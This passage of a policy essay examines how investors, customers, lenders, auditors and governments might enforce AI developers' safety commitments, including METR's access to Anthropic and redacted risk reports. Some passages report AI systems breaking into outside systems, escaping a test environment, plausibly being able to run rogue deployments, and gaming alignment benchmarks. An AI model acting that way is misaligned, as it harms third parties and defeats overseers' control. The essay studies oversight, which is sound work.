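A developer can also comply with its safety framework by weakening it. Suppose the framework says the developer will stop training if a model scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. The next model is expected to score 60, so the developer raises the limit to 70. An auditor who checks the model against the current framework will find that it complies, and will need the old version to notice the change.

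Critics have noticed several developers loosening their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A month later, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers it had to protect the model's weights against. Such changes can be sensible, since developers wrote the early frameworks by guessing at dangers nobody had yet measured, and some of the rules may turn out not to protect anyone. But an outsider can't tell from the edit alone whether the developer has learned something or wants to release a model on time.

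Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training or deploying more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The third version dropped those unilateral commitments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had given in to market incentives and called the change a pragmatic response to new realities, according to Attack of the Fanboy. He had hoped in 2023 that rivals would adopt similar rules. People who suspected a commercial motive could cite the $30 billion that Anthropic had just raised from investors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

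According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That defense has some merit, because if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, customers move to the others, and the careful developer loses its influence over the industry without making the world much safer. But the old commitment was valuable to investors and buyers because keeping it could have lost Anthropic business. It gave them a fixed line that they could have seen Anthropic cross. After February they had to judge the company's reasoning case by case, mostly from evidence that the company chose.

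### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. They also said it had quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules.

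The signatories are an unusual mix. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, the Nobel economist who co-wrote the model of shareholder voting in *Exit versus Voice*. Safety campaigners signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*, the CAIS newsletter). Some think Anthropic is too reckless, and others presumably dislike its influence over regulation. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

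The charge of racing is mostly a dispute about strategy, because Anthropic doesn't hide the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he said the risk from current models remained low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic also warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus. A company that says its own product might be catastrophic isn't greenwashing in the usual sense. Nate Soares (So8res 2026), a signatory who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a different criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it worse must also do everything possible to change that situation, and that Anthropic hasn't.

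The charge about weakened pledges is largely accurate, but "quietly" is harder to defend because Anthropic published the new policy and Kaplan explained it to the press.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices, and that leaked in October, gives the lobbying charge some support. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, and it set a high bar for the federal government to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic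 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Amodei had answered most of these criticisms in October, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner. He said that Anthropic must be at the frontier to lead a "race to the top", showing that careful development is possible and so raising the standard for everyone. He listed choices that had cost the company money, including its support for California's SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons, its delay of the Mythos model and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. He also accepted that Anthropic had handled some things badly, such as a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

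The critics and the company can both be right about the facts. The AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first, yet Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and president of the institute that publishes it, both signed the statement. A C+ can be the highest grade and still be a poor one. A bank choosing between three developers needs the ranking, but a pension fund deciding whether to own any frontier developer needs to know whether the best one is good enough, which a ranking can't establish.

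Careful conduct is hard to interpret because it is also good marketing. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe have appealed to business customers and investors, according to Fortune (2026). If so, the company benefits from looking cautious whether or not it is cautious.

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause is much better evidence than a pledge, because a company that cared only about profit would be reluctant to copy it. However, outsiders don't know whether the next model was ready. If it needed another two months of work anyway, the first two months of the pause delayed nothing. Customers can confirm that no new model has appeared, but they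 can't see how Anthropic uses unreleased models internally.

### What evaluators inside the company can see

Since October 2026, Anthropic has given some outsiders inside access under an arrangement described in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six staff from the evaluator METR got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

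This was a real change in terms. METR had begun *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) earlier, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But an unused veto gives readers little reassurance, because they never see the reviews that a company does suppress.

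METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic safety argument illustrates what an evaluator can add (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the sample was too small to support much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. An investor who read only Anthropic's report would have reached a correct conclusion without knowing that the argument for it was poor.

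A second case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice problems. In August, Anthropic's public report said the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which could read both versions, calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97. Readers of the public report would probably have pictured a smaller number, though its wording wasn't false.

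In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have worked that out from the public report. Companies also have the strongest reason to judge themselves generously on this point, because crossing a threshold can oblige them to do more.

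### What an investor or buyer would see

METR read much more than it published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the important ones in general terms.

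Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make the whole industry more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. For now, readers mainly have to rely on METR's promise that it has described every redaction that mattered.

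So an investor has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is independent. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from any one developer. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It can't buy that access elsewhere. During the assessment that ended in October, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. A developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could invite a different one next time. Factory auditors found fewer violations when the factory paid them, and wanting to be invited back might affect AI evaluators in a similar way.

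Developers also decide which evaluators get access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, didn't get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited by City AM. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed the November statement. That may reassure Anthropic's critics, but a buyer might question Hugging Face's neutrality as an evaluator because one of its founders has already taken a public position.

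Even complete access wouldn't settle the most serious question, which is whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks the science isn't advanced enough yet to talk of "auditing" such claims. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks accounts against detailed, shared rules, and a regulator inspects the auditor's work.

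An outside evaluator can still be useful without agreed rules, especially if it examines several developers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Investors can't easily dismiss such a finding as a company's marketing or a rival's complaint, but it describes the companies as a group, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one developer over another.

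Timing is a problem too. A pension fund that owned Anthropic shares would have learned about the early warning threshold on 5 November, when the models in question were almost four months old. Because Anthropic is now listed in the United States, the fund can't easily get the private version sooner. Securities rules generally stop a company from giving important information to only some investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and a fund that agreed couldn't legally trade on it.

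A large customer is in a better position than an investor because it usually has no shares to trade. Before signing a contract, it can ask to read more under a confidentiality agreement, and choose another supplier if the developer refuses. But it should check that the evaluator studied the danger it cares about. A hospital choosing a model for its medicines chatbot would get little help from METR's November findings, which concern the speed of AI research, not drug doses.

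## What would make investor and buyer pressure enforceable?

A hospital that has read a developer's confidential test results still needs a way to make the developer act on them. People have proposed several, mostly copied from bank lending, factory safety or government contracting, but nobody has yet tried most of them on a frontier developer.

### Safety terms in loans and funding contracts

Banks often attach conditions, called covenants, to their loans. Dai, Macciocchi and Morris describe three kinds that deal with pollution in *Environmental Covenants and Lenders' Economic Incentives*. A compliance covenant obliges the borrower to obey environmental law, an information covenant gives the lender access to the borrower's sites and records, and an action covenant requires the borrower to clean up contamination. Breaking one commonly counts as a default even if the borrower has never missed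 a payment, so the lender can demand full repayment.

Lenders could write similar covenants for AI safety. If a group of banks lent the invented developer $5 billion, the contract might include this term:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the Company will give an evaluator that the Lenders choose 30 days' access to it, and will fix every critical fault the evaluator reports. The Company will tell the Lenders about a serious incident within 72 hours, and about a change to its safety framework 30 days in advance. If the Company breaks any of these promises and does not fix the breach within 15 days, the Lenders may treat it as a default.

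The developer could remedy a premature release by withdrawing the model until the evaluator finished. If it refused, the lenders could raise the interest rate by half a percentage point, which would cost it $25 million a year. They could also demand immediate repayment of the $5 billion loan. If another bank would lend that amount at one percentage point more, the developer would pay an extra $50 million a year, far less than the $400 million safeguard.

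The threat is stronger if the developer's other loans contain cross-default clauses, which let those lenders demand repayment too. A developer with $40 billion of debt would pay an extra $400 million a year to replace it all. But a default on that scale could also bankrupt the developer and lose the lenders money, so they would probably waive the breach for a fee. The developer's promises to share information may be more useful, because lenders would get test results and early warnings without having to demand repayment.

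Pollution covenants in loans have a fairly good record where the law is strict. Jiang and three colleagues found at least one in 42% of the loans they studied, though about half of those loans asked only for disclosure. Borrowers with covenants cut their toxic releases more in states where regulators inspected factories more often. Lenders care about pollution because a borrower's clean-up bill can rank ahead of its debt to the bank, as Dai and colleagues explain. One of their examples is the chemical company Tronox, which faced a bill of $5.15 billion in 2014. Banks would have the same motive to watch an AI developer only if courts made developers pay for the harm their models do.

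Loans that reward good conduct have done worse. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets ESG targets. In *ESG Lending* (2025), Kim, Kumar and colleagues found that borrowers that disclosed little about these terms had significantly worse ESG performance after taking out the loan, while those that disclosed more maintained their good performance. Kai Du and colleagues found neither cheaper loans nor better conduct, although the banks that offered the loans attracted more deposits. A safety covenant should therefore be public, so that outsiders can see whether it requires anything difficult.

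Investors who buy shares can use warranties instead. The British template for venture deals asks a company to guarantee that its AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm, according to Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026). The American template mainly covers software licences and ownership of AI-assisted work. The British wording is so broad that a fund might struggle to prove a breach.

Angelo Calvello, a pension trustee and Institutional Investor columnist, pointed out in summer 2026 that no standard covenant applies when an AI system does something its developers didn't intend. That July, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Calvello wants pension funds to find out from private equity managers who can verify a company's safety controls, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a release.

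The most sought-after companies can refuse such terms. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that their founders are now cutting back investors' vetoes, sometimes as early as the first round from professional investors. Most start-ups still accept the standard protections.

### A binding agreement among customers

Under the Bangladesh Accord, unions could take a clothing brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. Large AI customers could sign a similar contract, each promising to buy only from developers that passed an agreed set of outside tests and to pay a penalty if it broke that promise. No group of AI customers is known to have signed such a contract.

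The first section's example needed seventeen hospital chains to enforce the $400 million safeguard. If a shared evaluator raised the chance of discovering a breach from 50% to 90%, and the risk of arbitration raised the chance of cancelling from 80% to 95%, each chain would impose an expected penalty of about $51 million, so eight chains would be enough. But the penalty for a chain that failed to cancel after a breach would have to exceed its cost of switching developers. If switching cost $15 million, that penalty would have to be far larger than the $2.3 million that one brand paid under the Accord.

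Buyers also depend on a few developers. If none of them passed the tests, the signatories could keep their promise only by giving up frontier AI. To avoid this, the promise could apply only to new models. A hospital could then keep using last year's model until the new one passed, so its service would continue without the improvement. The developer would lose the extra revenue it hoped to earn by releasing early. This works only if the developer agrees in advance to keep the old model running. Customers can also keep a second supplier tested and ready, though they would have to pay for the extra work.

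In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, Alex Friedman, co-founder of the data company Novata, proposes that sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments invest only where companies and fund managers meet agreed standards of AI oversight. The funds would send data on their exposure to a neutral non-profit, which would publish benchmarks. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits.

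Friedman's main precedent is the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a set of labour and civil rights standards for American companies in South Africa. Large investors supported them, but the precedent is mixed because Leon Sullivan, the minister who wrote them, renounced them ten years later and called for a total boycott.

### Auditors that developers don't choose

Independent audits supply information, and some states have begun to require them. From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's AI safety law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and give the full report to the attorney general. The law excludes auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but the developer still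 chooses the auditor.

California's governor signed two related laws in September 2026. One covers organisations that check whether AI models comply with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The non-profit Fathom had backed an earlier version of the first law that would have set up voluntary testing panels (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)). A register can keep out auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors who depend on developers for their next job would still be tempted to be lenient.

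The Gujarat experiment dealt with that temptation by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common pool and rechecking their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources of funding for AI auditors, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-risk industries and a levy on developers. It doesn't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of firms that do poor work.

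A levy could be small. If five developers each had $10 billion in annual revenue and paid 0.1% of it, they would raise $50 million a year, enough to employ 200 specialists at $250,000 each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, so a levy could expand the field considerably.

Better pay wouldn't solve every problem. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say the two highest aren't yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which could happen within weeks for a frontier model.

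### One requirement for many governments

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers too.

Governments would have more leverage if they all set the same condition. A government that provides 2% of the hypothetical developer's revenue can threaten $120 million of its profit. If the government has a 50% chance of discovering a breach and an 80% chance of then cancelling its contract, the expected penalty is $48 million. Ten such governments would raise the expected penalty to $480 million, which is enough to enforce the safeguard.

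Joint testing is the closest thing to a trial. In July 2025 eight countries and the European Commission announced a joint evaluation of AI agents, but they didn't tie purchases to the results. The American cities that share forms attach them to purchases but can't test frontier models themselves.

The Pentagon's suspension of outside cybersecurity assessments (CMMC) shows the risk of requiring more audits than auditors can carry out. But the Pentagon had thousands of suppliers to assess, while governments would have only a few frontier developers. If five developers each had four major releases a year, auditing every release would take 20 audits a year. Political disagreement is probably a bigger obstacle than auditor capacity, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude. Other governments could act without the United States if they bought enough AI.

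### Making false safety claims expensive

Lawsuits over safety claims would rely on American laws that already punish some false claims. If a developer certified in a government contract that outsiders had tested each model before release, and took the money without having the tests done, it could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. In the first section, the developer ignored a ministry that had only a 10% chance of discovering a breach, because the expected penalty of $144 million was less than the cost of the safeguard. Suppose the developer had falsely certified the tests in its $3 billion contract, and a court put the government's loss at half the price. The developer would owe $4.5 billion if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be $450 million, which is more than the safeguard would cost.

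However, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false claim must matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials kept paying a developer they knew had skipped the tests, a case would probably fail. The False Claims Act is also weak when the government pays very little, because damages are based on triple its loss. For Anthropic's $1-per-user offer, that would be a few million dollars at most, plus fines.

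Investors who buy shares in a US public offering can sue the company over a false statement of an important fact in the offering documents, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can recover no more than the offering price. If a false safety claim in those documents came to light and Anthropic's shares fell 20% below the offering price, buyers in its $81.3 billion offering could claim about $16 billion. But most of that money would come from the company, and therefore from its other shareholders, and none would go to people harmed by its models.

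Both remedies require the developer to have made a claim specific enough to be proved false. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators rarely verify developers' claims, partly because developers seldom make claims precise enough to check. Illinois's audits could help, and Cooley expects their findings to become evidence in some cases. Developers have reason to keep their promises vague, so buyers would have to insist on precise wording before they sign.

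### Laws that require due diligence

The European Union's 2024 corporate sustainability due diligence directive requires large companies to look for and try to prevent harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and supply chains. The UN Working Group has asked governments to require similar checks from companies that buy AI. Such a law gives buyers a motive to act, because they risk a penalty themselves if they ignore their suppliers' conduct.

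The EU cut the directive heavily before it applied to anyone. The version that took effect in March 2026 covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover (Morrison Foerster, *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*). That reduced the number of companies covered by about 70%, to 2,907 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). They must comply from July 2029, and fines can't exceed 3% of worldwide turnover (Reed Smith). The EU also removed the common rules that would have let victims sue in any member state, leaving the question to national law (Clifford Chance, 2026). It deleted a clause that might have led to similar duties for investors (CMS, *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*).

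France has had a similar law since 2017. In 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal service, to improve its plan for preventing abuses after a trade union sued over undocumented workers at La Poste's subcontractors. The court didn't order particular changes at the subcontractors.

Under the directive, a large European company would have to consider how its data-labelling contractors treat their workers, but it's much less clear that it would have to consider whether a stranger could use its supplier's model to make a weapon. Buyers might also lack leverage. A carmaker that spends $20 million a year on a frontier model accounts for 0.2% of the hypothetical developer's revenue, so even if the law gave the carmaker a strong motive to demand tests, the developer could still refuse.

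### Antitrust claims and anti-ESG laws

Investors and buyers who act together risk breaking antitrust law, which bans agreements that reduce competition. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. They alleged that the three had used their shares in coal companies to cut production, and that this had raised prices. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

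Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and promised not to use share sales, or the threat of them, to make a company act in a particular way (Climate Litigation Database). The promise probably matters more than the money, because Vanguard gave up one of an investor's two main threats. BlackRock and State Street chose to keep fighting the lawsuit (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Vanguard Settles on ESG*, 2026).

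The states' antitrust theory depends on lower output. Investors who jointly ask AI developers to publish test results don't reduce output, so they run less legal risk than investors who ask every developer to delay its next model, though the delay might do much more for safety. Investors can avoid that risk by asking legislators to require the delay, since American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. They have made little use of this option. The Principles for Responsible Investment noted that investors were largely absent from the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

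Friedman argues that the investors' compact carries no antitrust risk because members would share data through a neutral body. The model for that body is the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers set up in 1971 to pool their data on losses. But a group of states later sued the office and several insurers, alleging a boycott of certain kinds of coverage, and in 1993 the Supreme Court let part of the case go ahead. Sharing benchmarks is fairly safe, but jointly refusing to invest is much closer to the boycott the states alleged.

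Some US states have also penalised investors for considering ESG. A 2021 Texas law barred the state from investing in, or giving certain contracts to, financial companies that "boycott" fossil fuel producers. Its definition of a boycott included any action meant to "limit commercial relations" with them without an ordinary business purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* (2026). A federal judge struck the law down in February 2026. The law never covered AI, but a state that wanted to protect its AI industry could pass a similar one with a narrower definition of a boycott.

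The Texas law is also evidence that financial pressure can work. State funds withdrew billions of dollars from companies on the state's list, and Texas removed BlackRock from the list after it left two climate initiatives, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas had a lot of money to withhold, could see who belonged to a climate group, and badly wanted the result. But other states were also pressuring BlackRock, and leaving a group is a much smaller concession than delaying a model, which an investor might want an AI developer to do.

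### Fiduciary duty and owners of the whole market

Many fund managers and pension trustees think their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put clients' or members' interests first, rules out paying for other people's safety. Calvello replies that a careful investor must ask about any foreseeable risk that could affect returns, and that AI safety is now such a risk. This is a good argument for asking questions, which costs little, but a weaker one for accepting lower returns.

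The "universal owner" argument is meant to close that gap. A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, that holds shares in almost every company and so can't escape damage to the whole economy. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, calls itself one and says it has a duty to act on AI risks. Friedman makes the same case for sovereign funds, public pensions and endowments, putting the assets they manage at over $75 trillion.

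In the first section, a fund that owned 1% of every company gained $5 million a year from the developer's safeguard and paid $4 million towards it. If persuading the developer costs the fund another $2 million a year, the fund loses $1 million a year overall. Five such funds could share the cost of persuasion and each still gain, but by acting together they would have to worry about antitrust law.

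Fund managers gain even less than the funds' owners. A manager whose clients own 5% of every company would earn those clients $5 million a year, which adds about $62.5 million to the value of their shares if investors want an 8% return. If the manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, it earns about $31,000 more a year, which wouldn't pay for one employee. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (2019) similarly argues that, on climate change, managers' incentives run against the long-term interests of the owners they work for. Owners could pay managers separately for this work or do it themselves.

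The universal owner's case also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The pension fund in an earlier example had $100 billion in shares and lost $1.5 billion from a one-year slowdown in AI. If a catastrophe would destroy $50 billion, half its portfolio, the slowdown pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least three percentage points. A year of extra safety work might do that if the risk is above 10% within a decade, as Evan Hubinger estimates, but not if the total risk is only 1%.

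The $400 million safeguard is much easier to justify, because the fund's share of the cost is only $4 million a year. A trustee could support it on financial grounds alone if it lowered the yearly chance of that $50 billion loss by more than 0.008 percentage points, or about one in 12,500. Trustees would still need evidence of a reduction that large, and few could judge that evidence without an outside evaluator.
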